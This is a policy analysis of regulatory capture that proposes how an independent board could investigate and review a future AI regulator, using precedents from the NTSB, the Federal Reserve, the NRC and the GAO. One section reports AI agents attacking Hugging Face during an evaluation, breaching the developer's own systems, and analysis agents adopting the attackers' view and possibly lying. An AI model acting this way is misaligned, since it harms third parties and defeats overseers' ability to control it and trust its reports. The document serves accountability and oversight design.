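The board had less success with combustible dust. In 2006 it identified 281 dust fires and explosions over 25 years, which had killed 119 people, and asked OSHA for a general safety standard. In February 2008 a dust explosion at a sugar refinery in Georgia killed 14 more. OSHA began work on a standard in 2009 and dropped it in 2017. The difference fits the pattern in the NTSB's record, because more inspections at oil refineries needed no new rule, while a dust standard would have imposed costs on many industries at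 once.

President Trump's budgets also repeatedly proposed abolishing the Chemical Safety Board during his first term. For more than a year from 2020, the board had only one member, and unfinished investigations piled up. In 2025, his administration again proposed giving the board no funding and planned to close it by the end of September 2026, arguing that it duplicated work the two regulators could do. Congress rejected the closure and funded the board for 2026.

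The argument about duplication leaves out the Chemical Safety Board's main advantage over OSHA, which is that the board doesn't have to judge its own rules and inspections. The NTSB has the same advantage over the FAA. It also has far more public support than the board, because plane crashes frighten millions of voters who fly, while most people will never go near a refinery. Public support for an agency that investigates AI failures might be closer to the Chemical Safety Board's in quiet years and closer to the NTSB's after a disaster.

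### When a regulator investigates itself

The Federal Reserve examined its own conduct after Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. The bank had about $209 billion in assets, and its customers had tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. Michael Barr, the governor responsible for bank supervision, led the review and published it seven weeks after the failure, along with examination records that the Federal Reserve normally keeps confidential.

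The review blamed the bank's managers first, but said that examiners had not grasped how serious the bank's weaknesses were and had acted too slowly on those they did see. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks had. In 2022, examiners had started preparing a formal agreement to force improvements, but they never finished it. Some staff described pressure to collect more evidence before they criticised a bank, much as officials at the nuclear regulator had come to demand near-certain proof of danger before closing Davis-Besse.

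Outsiders broadly confirmed this account. On the same day, the GAO reported that the Federal Reserve had been slow to escalate its concerns. That September, the Federal Reserve's inspector general, who is more independent than the supervision staff but still works within the organisation, criticised its handling of the bank. But like Britain's Financial Services Authority after Northern Rock, the Federal Reserve was candid about a failure that was already public.

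Barr was also an awkward choice to lead the review because he had been in charge of supervision for almost eight months before the failure, and the review put much of the blame on policies adopted under his predecessor. Another governor, Michelle Bowman, complained that a single governor had produced it and called for an independent review. An agreed account of the failure also didn't settle how to respond to it. Barr wanted supervisors to act faster and more forcefully. When Bowman took over supervision in 2025, she told examiners to concentrate on serious financial risks and spend less time on procedure, which she thought had distracted them from the dangers at Silicon Valley Bank.

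### Who investigated OpenAI's agents?

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI investigated and invited three outside researchers to investigate too. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) disclosed the terms on which they worked.

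The investigators spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits and interviewed nine of its researchers in some depth. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, but only about 285 during the first two visits. OpenAI gave them the much broader set after they pointed out that the first was incomplete. Cotra told reporters that they learned some of the most important facts on their last day, according to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

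OpenAI decided which dates and questions the researchers could cover. The scope left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repetition. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers could say in general terms where it had done so, and they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

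| | A typical NTSB investigation | The outside inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The board | OpenAI, by invitation |
| Who sets the scope | The board | OpenAI |
| Access to evidence | The board can issue subpoenas | What OpenAI agreed to share |
| Time | Often a year or more | Six days on site, and a report four weeks after the first visit |
| Who decides what to withhold | The board, within the law on trade secrets | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
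| Does it examine the regulator? | Yes | No federal agency had licensed the developer |

METR's outside inquiry depended on OpenAI's permission and its models. METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of the models, worth about $400,000. The researchers had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers caught the agents making mistakes and adopting the attackers' point of view, and could not rule out that the agents had lied.

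Wijk and colleagues depended on developers' goodwill, and they admit that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again, but they stand by their conclusions. They praise OpenAI for its openness, and their report revealed embarrassing details that the company could have kept to itself.

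Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, told reporters that the inquiry had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' breach of OpenAI's own systems mattered more for judging how serious the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argued that makers of nuclear and aircraft systems also care about trade secrets, yet outsiders already get access to those systems. OpenAI said the collaboration set an important precedent.

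No standing public body in the United States had the job of finding out why the attack happened. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that even reporting such incidents was still voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report certain serious incidents to the state's emergency office, but unlike the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), that office does not investigate causes. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) quotes lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, who say that no federal agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such incidents, and who propose a body modelled on the NTSB.

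The nearest equivalent was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022. It published a severe report in 2024 on security failures at Microsoft, but it had no power to issue subpoenas, and some of its members worked for technology companies. At a Senate hearing that year, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued that investigators needed subpoenas where companies had profits to protect, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. The board stopped work in January 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed its members.

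### Proposals for an AI investigation board

Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, introduced in September 2026, would fill much of this gap. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a five-member board that could issue subpoenas, would have to publish its findings and would not regulate anyone. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

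Under the bill, the board would examine breakdowns in regulatory oversight as well as companies' mistakes. It would also examine near misses, which people could report anonymously. Near misses are much more common than disasters, and studying them could reveal a regulator's weakness before it led to deaths. But the board would deal with cybersecurity incidents, so it might have no authority to ask why a regulator had licensed a model that helped someone make a biological weapon.

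*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a second proposal in November, after a series of technology outages. A bill from Senator Warner's office (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within the Commerce Department, with some members chosen by the Secretary of Commerce. If Congress also put the regulator in that department, as the FRONTIER Act would, the board would be poorly placed to criticise the regulator. The NTSB was in a similar position before 1974.

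Investigators also need to learn about incidents and have the evidence preserved. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department, which would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. A bill mandating kill switches for AI models would also require companies to preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). When the NTSB investigated two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system, it found that no federal rule requires such systems to record data during a crash, according to Skores (2026), *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to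 fatal SUV crashes in 2024*.

METR wants developers to log every serious case of agents misbehaving and to let independent researchers lead, or at least review, inquiries into the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, those researchers would need to run the models involved and study the data used to train them. METR had documented 44 incidents at leading developers by May 2026. A public board could not investigate all of them in depth, so a developer would have good reason to lobby over which ones it chose.

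## Can a regulator resist industry if politicians control it?

A developer that cannot win over a regulator can try to win over the politicians who appoint and dismiss its leaders and set its budget. This may take less effort. The company might have to persuade dozens of agency officials, one application at a time, but a president who shares its view can replace the agency's leaders with people who already agree. Rules on gifts and later employment would not help, because the new leaders would not need favours to be lenient.

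### What protection costs

Legislatures have several ways to protect a regulator from this kind of pressure, and each takes some control away from voters.

| Protection | How it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Officials know how long they will serve | A poor official may stay for years |
| Staggered terms | No president can fill every seat at once | A new president inherits officials who oppose the policies voters chose |
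| Removal only for cause | The president must show misconduct or neglect, and a disagreement is not enough | Voters cannot change the regulator's policy by changing the president |
| Independent funding | Legislators cannot punish a decision by cutting the budget | Legislators lose their easiest way to restrain the agency |

Staggered terms and protection from dismissal work best together. Suppose an AI commission has five members and one term ends each year. A president who has to wait for vacancies cannot appoint a majority until the third year. But if he can dismiss members at will, he can remove his opponents on his first day, and staggering the terms achieves very little.

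Independent funding also fails to protect an agency if the president controls the person who spends the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its budget from the Federal Reserve rather than a yearly vote in Congress, but in February 2025 its acting director, whom Trump chose, declined the next instalment. Relying on Congress for money can even protect an agency from a president, as when Congress kept the Chemical Safety Board open after Trump proposed closing it.

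### Trump v. Slaughter

For most of the past century, American law allowed Congress to limit a president's power to dismiss regulators. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. By law, a president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt gave no such reason. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate, reasoning that the FTC's work was closer to that of a legislature or a court than to the president's.

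In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and the FTC's other remaining Democrat, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. The Court reasoned that these are all executive powers, which the Constitution gives to the president, so he must be able to dismiss anyone who uses them. It overruled what remained of the 1935 decision.

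Roberts argued that voters need to know whom to blame when officials use power badly. He added that agencies protected from the president are still subject to political pressure, because they often become more obedient to Congress. This is a reasonable point about capture, since an industry with friends on the committee that oversees its regulator may prefer an agency that the president cannot correct. But the ruling also means that a company with sway over one president can influence many more regulators.

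Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, called the decision "grievously wrong". She and two colleagues pointed to a tradition of independent agencies that began in 1887 and asked why the Federal Reserve should be the exception. On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire, stay in her job while her case continued. The Court relied partly on the Federal Reserve's resemblance to the national banks of the early republic, a history that a new AI commission could not claim.

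### What Congress can still do

A body that licensed AI models would make rules, decide applications and punish violations. After *Slaughter*, the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will, even if a law forbade it. When the Court strikes down such a restriction, it usually leaves the rest of the law in force. Congress might therefore create a powerful commission, expecting it to be independent, and end up giving its power to the president. Congress could guard against this by providing that the commission's strongest powers lapse if a court removes its independence.

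A private standards body like the one Hassabis proposed would not entirely escape political control. The president could not fire its directors himself, but federal courts have accepted FINRA's role only because the SEC supervises it, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The president can now very probably fire the SEC's commissioners at will.

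A reviewing committee has a better chance of lawful protection. The Court said Congress may still set up independent agencies to help with its own work, citing an earlier case about powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A committee that examined the regulator's files and reported to Congress might qualify. The president already cannot dismiss the head of the GAO, who serves a 15-year term.

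The Court did not say how far this exception extends. The NTSB also investigates and recommends without giving orders, but it can subpoena companies. Trump dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, although the law allowed removal only for cause. A reviewing committee that could fine developers or suspend a licence would be much harder to protect than one that could only report. Hiriart and colleagues' theory, however, favours investigators whose findings have consequences for the company.

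*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes other ways to limit a president's influence over a commission. Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present before the commission acts, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. If no more than three of five commissioners could belong to one party and every approval needed four votes, the president's party would need at least one vote from outside the party.

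A president could respond by firing the other party's members and leaving their seats empty, so that the commission could not act. If developers need a licence to release a model, this would keep every new model off the market, and developers would press the president to fill the seats. The voting rule would therefore be a safeguard under a licensing law, though a damaging one if the models it held up were safe. But if developers can release a model unless the commission objects, paralysis would let them release models unchecked, as a captured regulator would.

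The Congressional Research Service also notes that the ruling leaves the position of lower-ranking officials unclear and may affect job protection for ordinary civil servants. An engineer who refuses to approve a dangerous model depends on that protection. Until courts settle the matter, Congress cannot be sure it can stop the president from firing her.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025

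The NRC had the usual protections, including five commissioners with staggered five-year terms. Trump began to take control of it a year before the Supreme Court confirmed that he could dismiss regulators like Slaughter. In a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), he accused the agency of trying to prevent remote risks without enough regard for the cost.

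His case is worth considering. Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors that were later finished, but only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so it collects more in fees when a review is slow. Blocking a reactor can also lead to deaths if the electricity comes from a more polluting source instead. Congress had already told the NRC in 2024 not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

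The order required the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to enforce the deadline by capping its hourly fees. It also required staff cuts, although teams that license new reactors could grow. It limited the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the work required by law and directed it to concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" licensing issues. McDermott and Daly (2025) reported for the Associated Press that other orders that month let the energy secretary approve some advanced reactor designs. His department also promotes nuclear power, a combination of duties that Congress had tried to end when it created the NRC.

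Three weeks later the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, in a two-sentence email. He was the first commissioner fired since the NRC began work in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Hanson said Trump had given no cause and had broken the law. Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, said organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction", as Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) reported.

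Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the nuclear industry, said the dismissal undermined the agency's independence. He also argued in Government Executive (2025) that shrinking the advisory committee made little sense because it had recently added experts to deal with unfamiliar reactor designs. The dismissal may not even have served the industry well, since experts warned that it could delay reviews of new technology (Behr, 2025, *Trump firing of NRC commissioner jars agency's leadership*).

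This is clearer evidence of political control than of capture. Trump acted openly and gave reasons that many voters accept, and critics blamed him rather than the reactor companies for Hanson's removal. Still, a company that wanted a more lenient NRC could now get one by persuading the White House. Commissioners who watched a colleague lose his job might also become more lenient without being asked.

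The advisory committee survived because a president cannot repeal a statute. It must still review new reactors and proposed safety standards, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and was recruiting a new member in May 2026. A July 2026 draft bill (House of Representatives, 2026) would change the committee's role in licensing, and its wording allows for applications on which the committee has written no report. Congress should define an AI review committee's duties in law, because the 2025 order could remove only the work that the law had left to the NRC's discretion.

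### AI policy by presidential decision

The White House had no AI regulator to direct in 2026, so it dealt with developers itself. In June the Commerce Department, citing national security risks, made Anthropic suspend access to two of its newest models. It did so using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks.

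The government had serious reasons to act, because Anthropic's Mythos models were unusually good at breaking into computer systems and Congress had passed no law to deal with them. Existing powers let officials intervene at once. Political scientist Francis Fukuyama, writing in Persuasion, credited people in the national security agencies with raising real concerns, but he found it unclear who had final authority to make rules for AI, or on what basis.

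The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this kind of policy "presidential regulation". As Ramzanali and Lenhart summarise their argument, it is less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute or an agency's ordinary rules. The June restrictions fit that description. When a regulator lifts a restriction, it can publish evidence that the danger has passed, and a court can check its reasoning. When a restriction is lifted through private negotiation, it is much harder to tell whether the developer fixed the problem or had enough influence to get the restriction removed.

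Presidential policy can also change completely after an election. Mehta notes that the administration revoked the previous president's main order on AI and in 2025 redirected the government's AI testing centre towards standards and innovation. A developer that dislikes the current policy may gain more by supporting another candidate than by complying.

The June restrictions did not favour the companies, so presidential control does not always mean lenient treatment. But it does mean that one conversation can matter a great deal. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, and Trump later chose the voluntary White House Accord. The call may have made no difference, since some of Trump's advisers had opposed AI regulation from the start. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, an investigator would need to know what Trump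 intended before the call, which no agency file would record.

In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton can see classified evidence about AI that most regulators could not, but much of his advice may stay secret. He also works for the president, who can dismiss him at any time and will decide whether to propose a regulator if Clayton recommends one.

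### A protected regulator in Europe

European data protection authorities are an example of stronger independence. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, their members serve for at least four years, and governments can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. In March 2023 Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and ChatGPT went offline there for about four weeks. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the decision disproportionate, but the authority kept the order in force until OpenAI made changes.

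Legal protection has limits even there. Hungary removed its data protection commissioner in 2012 by replacing his whole office. The EU's highest court ruled against Hungary in 2014, more than two years after he lost the job. Governments also still choose the commissioners. In 2025 Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, appointed a former Meta lobbyist, Niamh Sweeney, as one of its data protection commissioners. She may prove a strict regulator, but rules against dismissal don't stop a government from appointing a lenient one.

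### When the regulator is the danger

Many people who worry about AI regulation fear that the regulator will misuse its power more than they fear that developers will control it. Officials who can stop a model could delay one company to help another, or demand that a model give answers they like. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which made it legally risky for military contractors to use its models. According to Fukuyama, Hegseth thought the company was too "woke". An independent regulator could abuse its position in the same way, and voters could not quickly remove it.

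Courts can do much to limit political interference with a regulator. They can require an agency to give reasons, overturn a decision that the evidence does not support, and suspend an order while they review it. Since 2024, American judges have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. But a developer could lose months of sales before it won its case, and judges are reluctant to second-guess officials who cite national security.

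Courts are also much better at restraining a harsh regulator than at correcting a lenient one. If officials refuse to license a model, its developer can sue immediately. If they approve a dangerous model, members of the public may struggle to show that it has harmed them personally, and American courts seldom review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule. Litigation therefore gives officials another reason to approve models, and more judicial review would do little to prevent capture.

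Legislators can reduce the risk of abuse by giving the regulator a narrow job. A law could limit it to a few catastrophic dangers, forbid it from considering the opinions a model expresses, and require it to publish its reasons or, if they are secret, show them to a judge. Fukuyama warns that detailed rules will soon fall behind the technology, so the regulator will need some discretion over how to test for those dangers, but not over which dangers to regulate.

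Congress could also make the regulator's powers expire unless lawmakers renew them. Regular renewal would give voters back some of the control they lose when officials are hard to dismiss. But developers would know when to lobby for weaker powers, and the regulator would lose its authority if Congress could not agree on a new law.

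## What would a reviewing committee for an AI regulator need?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has examined three American bank regulators for weaknesses that could lead to capture, and its difficulties are a good guide to what a reviewing committee would need. For *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), GAO auditors interviewed 69 staff at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the country's largest banks, and read three sets of examination files. In two of the three examinations, examiners had proposed corrective action that did not appear in the final letter to the bank, and the files did not explain how the team had decided to leave it out.

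There may have been a good reason. According to one file, the bank had begun to deal with the problem and another regulator planned to look at it. But OCC policy required staff to delete earlier drafts, so the auditors could not follow the argument. One letter was the ninth version, and the other eight were gone. None of the files contained notes of meetings with the bank, although 67 of the 69 staff said they regularly met and spoke with bank officials during examinations.

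When records are missing, a committee reviewing a bank regulator cannot tell whether officials gave way to a bank or changed their minds. An AI regulator should have to keep drafts, dissenting advice and notes of its dealings with developers from its first day, because no committee could recreate them later.

### Members, money and remit

If the president appoints both the regulator's leaders and the committee's members, a developer that wins over the president can influence both. Congressional leaders of the two parties could choose the members instead, though the committee might then split along party lines. Alternatively, scientific and engineering academies could draw up a short list for the president.

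A short list of candidates is weak protection if the president can ignore it. By law, a ten-member commission recommends at least three candidates to lead the GAO. In late 2026 the White House nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the president's budget office, without going through that process, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*. A Senate committee approved him in December by eight votes to seven, and the full Senate has yet to vote. Ueland promised to be nonpartisan, but FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* reported that 540 former GAO employees warned that if one party sees the office's leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss".

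Members of an AI committee should serve a single long term. Shipton lists reappointment at the government's discretion among the things that weaken formally independent regulators, and it would weaken their reviewers too.

A reasonable compromise on membership would bar every member from holding shares in developers, consulting for them or discussing jobs with them. The chair and most members would also need to have had no ties to developers for five years. Experts who had recently worked in industry could advise but not vote, and nobody could review a decision they had helped to make. Only asking members to declare their interests would be too weak. Excluding anyone who had ever worked for a frontier developer would be easy to check, but the committee might not understand what it was reading, since the skill to test frontier models has become concentrated in private companies, according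 to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Recruiting from other fields would ease the shortage and make reviewers less likely to all fail for the same reason. Someone must also check for conflicts of interest each time the committee assigns a case. The OCC relied mainly on employees to recuse themselves. In 2019 the GAO recommended that the OCC check for conflicts before staffing an examination, and in October 2024 the OCC's project to do so was still behind schedule.

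The committee's money could come from a yearly budget, a levy on developers or a single grant for several years. The GAO has to ask Congress for its budget every year. For 2027 it requested 5.9 per cent more and still expected to lose 4.2 per cent of its staff, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Pledges Fraud Battle, Tech Advances With Higher 2027 Budget*. A levy would be steadier, but developers might then pay for both the regulator and the committee that reviews it. A five-year grant looks best, with a separate reserve for investigations so that investigating one disaster does not use up the money for ordinary reviews. Congress could still cancel the grant, but it would have to pass a law.

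The committee also needs permission to examine the effects of settled government policy. A speaker in a House of Lords debate complained that Britain's National Infrastructure Commission could not investigate the years of underinvestment in water systems that led to widespread sewage discharges, because its remit excluded such policy (Parallel Parliament, *Watchdogs (Industry and Regulators Committee Report)*, 2024). Under the same restriction, an AI committee could not ask whether a policy of staying ahead of China had led officials to approve models too readily. It should be free to report how a policy affects safety, while leaving the choice of policy to politicians.

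### Files, models and people to test them

The law should explicitly entitle the committee to see everything the regulator holds. The FRONTIER Act, as the U.S. House of Representatives received it, would require the Under Secretary to limit developers' incident reports to staff with a specific need to know. That is a sensible precaution, but officials could use it to deny the reports to a committee that Congress created later.

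A committee that saw only the regulator's files would handle fewer secrets and be easier to protect from dismissal by the president. But it could miss anything the developer had hidden from the regulator, as Boeing hid a test pilot's "catastrophic" simulator result from the FAA, so it would be safer to let the committee demand developers' records too. Even a clear right of access can fail. Senator Gary Peters accused the president's budget office of refusing to cooperate with GAO audits, according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*. The committee should be able to go to court quickly and to publish a list of what officials have withheld.

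To check what officials were told in a test report, the committee has to rerun the test on the same version of the model. The FRONTIER Act would make developers and verifiers keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but it does not require anyone to keep the version of the model that was assessed. Developers should have to store a sealed copy of every version the regulator approves.

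The committee could hire permanent testers, borrow them from a government laboratory or pay a contractor. A contractor may depend on developers for other work, and the laboratory may have advised the regulator on the original decision. Permanent testers would be more independent but harder to recruit. Rerunning three or four assessments a year would take far fewer people than the hundreds that Stein and colleagues thought a full public testing body might need, so a small permanent team seems feasible.

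### Telling capture from honest error

Honest officials can be expected to make mistakes in both directions, approving some dangerous models and delaying some safe ones. Mistakes that consistently help developers need an explanation. The committee could look for them in several ways:

| What the committee compares | What honest error would look like | What capture would look like | What could mislead the committee |
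|---|---|---|---|
| Staff advice and the final decision | Managers overrule staff in both directions and give reasons | Managers mostly overrule staff in the developer's favour | Staff may be too cautious, or may soften their advice before writing it down |
| Drafts before and after meetings with developers | Changes follow new evidence | Changes follow requests without new evidence | Developers may make their requests off the record |
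| The decision and a blind second decision | A second panel usually agrees | The panel would have refused many models that officials approved | The panel may recognise the model or share the officials' assumptions |
| Officials' decisions and their next jobs | Officials who join developers decided much as their colleagues did | They were more lenient, especially in their last months | Very few people leave each year |

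Suppose managers overruled their staff 12 times and sided with the developer in 11 of those cases. If they were equally likely to overrule in either direction, a result at least that favourable to developers would occur about three times in a thousand. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the staff may simply be more cautious than their managers. The committee would have to read the 12 files to see who had the better argument. Requiring managers to write down their reasons at the time would help. After the GAO's audit, the OCC began requiring examiners to explain why a proposed corrective action had not reached the final letter.

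A log of meetings should record what the developer asked for, what evidence it brought and what officials changed afterwards. One regional Federal Reserve Bank required a note-taker to record changes and disagreements at the meetings where examiners settled their findings. Changes after a meeting are often innocent, since the developer may have corrected a real mistake, but they are more suspicious if officials rarely change anything after meeting the developer's critics.

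To get a blind second decision, the committee would give outside experts the file as it stood on the day of the original decision, without the developer's name or the result. The committee should include some refusals among the files so that the experts cannot assume officials approved every model. Two panels should read each file to show how often competent people disagree anyway. If the panels disagree with each other in two cases out of ten, a regulator that disagrees with them in three is not unusual. But with only a handful of developers, an expert may still recognise a model from its test results.

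Rerunning the original tests can help the committee distinguish carelessness from bad luck. If those tests reveal the danger, officials could have seen it too. If only a test invented later reveals it, an honest mistake is more likely.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, failed at the simple task of tracking where its staff went. Its policy was to review the work of any lead examiner who took a job with a bank they had examined in the previous 18 months. But GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2020) found that the agency had no process for asking departing staff where they were going, so it could not reliably tell when a review was due. An AI regulator should ask everyone who leaves where they are going, and the committee should check again a year later.

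Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires proof that a developer meant to influence the regulator, which none of these comparisons provides. The committee could still report that decisions had favoured developers without good reason. It could use the word "capture" only when documents show how a developer brought this about.

### What ten approvals in a row can prove

Statistics will be of limited use because an AI regulator will make so few decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sound regulator refuses 20 per cent of applications and a captured one refuses 5 per cent. If each decision is independent, the chance of ten approvals in a row is:

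Sound regulator: 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 11 per cent

Captured regulator: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent

Ten straight approvals are therefore between five and six times as likely under capture. If the committee had previously put the chance of capture at 30 per cent, it should now raise that to about 70 per cent. That would be a good reason to open the files, but it would not prove capture, because a sound regulator would produce the same record about one time in nine.

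Raising the ratio to 20 to one would take 18 approvals in a row. If five developers each applied twice a year, that would take almost two years. A single refusal in ten decisions would also remove nearly all the evidence of capture, because the chance of exactly one refusal is about 27 per cent for the sound regulator and 32 per cent for the captured one. A captured regulator could therefore improve its record by refusing one small newcomer.

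Nobody knows how many applications a sound AI regulator would refuse. Developers who expected strict review might fix their models before applying, and the regulator could then rightly approve every application. The committee would therefore learn more from studying a few decisions closely than from counting approvals.

### Secrecy and speed

The committee's report needs to be public enough to put pressure on the regulator without teaching readers how to misuse a model. The usual compromise is a public report with a secret annex for cleared legislators. The FRONTIER Act would allow this when the Commerce Secretary tells Congress about an emergency order.

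The committee should decide what goes into the annex to its own reports, and security agencies that object should have to persuade a judge. Under the bill, a developer could black out parts of a verifier's report before publishing it, and the Under Secretary would settle complaints that the developer had removed too much. A captured Under Secretary could then help to hide the evidence of capture. The public version of the committee's reports should always contain its conclusion, its recommendations and the number of files it read.

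The committee could read the most sensitive files in the regulator's own secure rooms, to avoid giving spies another target. Officials would then see which files it requested, so it might ask for 30 and study only five to hide which cases interested it.

A yearly review would also examine many models that developers had already replaced. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that a one-time certificate is unreliable for a system that keeps changing. The FRONTIER Act deals with this partly by giving verifiers seven days to report that new information has undermined an earlier finding. A committee could read a few new decisions every month, issue urgent warnings as it went and save its yearly report for wider patterns. Reviewing a model that nobody uses any more can still reveal that managers routinely accept developers' claims without testing them, because officials' habits probably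 change more slowly than models do.

### Starting an investigation and getting an answer

If the committee can choose when to investigate, its members may avoid an embarrassing case. Requiring an investigation after certain events would prevent this. The FRONTIER Act lists serious incidents that developers would have to report within 72 hours, including the theft of a model, loss of control over it and catastrophic harm. But the reports would go to the Under Secretary, who might have approved the safeguards that failed. The committee should receive each report at the same time as the Under Secretary. It should also investigate when a verifier withdraws an earlier finding or when an official complains that managers ignored a danger.

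A full investigation of every report would overwhelm a small staff. Each report could instead trigger a two-week inquiry and an order to preserve evidence. Any two committee members could then insist on a full investigation. Requiring a majority would make it easier for a developer's friends on the committee to block one.

The regulator should have to answer each recommendation by a deadline, as the Transportation Secretary must answer the NTSB within 90 days. The committee should then keep checking, because regulators often change their first answer. The OCC agreed with one of the GAO's nine recommendations and disagreed with five, but it eventually carried out seven. Changes to its records took more than three years, which would be far too slow for AI.

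Legislators may not press for answers unless the reviewing committee prompts them. In one British parliament, the main financial conduct regulator gave evidence to parliamentary committees 36 times but the nuclear regulator only twice, according to the Institute for Government's *Parliament and regulators* (2024). A House of Lords committee proposed an Office for Regulatory Performance to investigate regulators and help Parliament question them (UK Parliament, *Urgent reform needed to improve accountability and performance of UK regulators*, 2024). A committee reviewing an AI regulator could do this more narrowly by sending legislators a list of overdue and rejected recommendations before each hearing.

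### One body or two, and could the GAO do it?

A single body could both review the regulator's effectiveness and investigate the causes of accidents. It would need only one set of scarce experts, and what they learned from an accident would improve the next review. The GAO has done both jobs for bank regulators. After studying how supervisors had dealt with banks that later failed, it urged the FDIC to rotate its examiners to keep them independent, as American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reported.

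A committee that both reviews the regulator and investigates its failures might have to investigate its own mistake, if it had earlier praised the testing that let a dangerous model through. Splitting the work between two bodies would avoid this, but they would compete for the same few experts. While experts are scarce, one committee with separate teams seems more practical. Someone from outside should lead an investigation if the committee has reviewed the relevant part of the regulator within the past three years.

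The quickest way to start would be to use the GAO. The FRONTIER Act already calls for a yearly GAO study of the verifiers, and Congress could add the Under Secretary to that study with one sentence. The GAO has experience auditing for capture, and the president cannot dismiss its head. But its audit of the OCC took two years and nine months, and the agency covers the whole federal government with about 3,000 people. The dispute over its next leader could also make one party distrust its findings. Congress could give the GAO a permanent AI unit with its own testers and a deadline for each review, and leave accidents to a separate board like the one Senator Markey has proposed.

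### An invented failure, step by step

Suppose a developer applies to an AI agency in February for a license for its model. One of the agency's testers finds that the filter meant to stop the model from planning cyberattacks fails in three attempts out of ten, and she advises delaying approval. The developer meets her managers and says it has repaired the filter. The managers approve the model in March without testing it again. In June, criminals use the model to shut down the computers of 40 hospitals.

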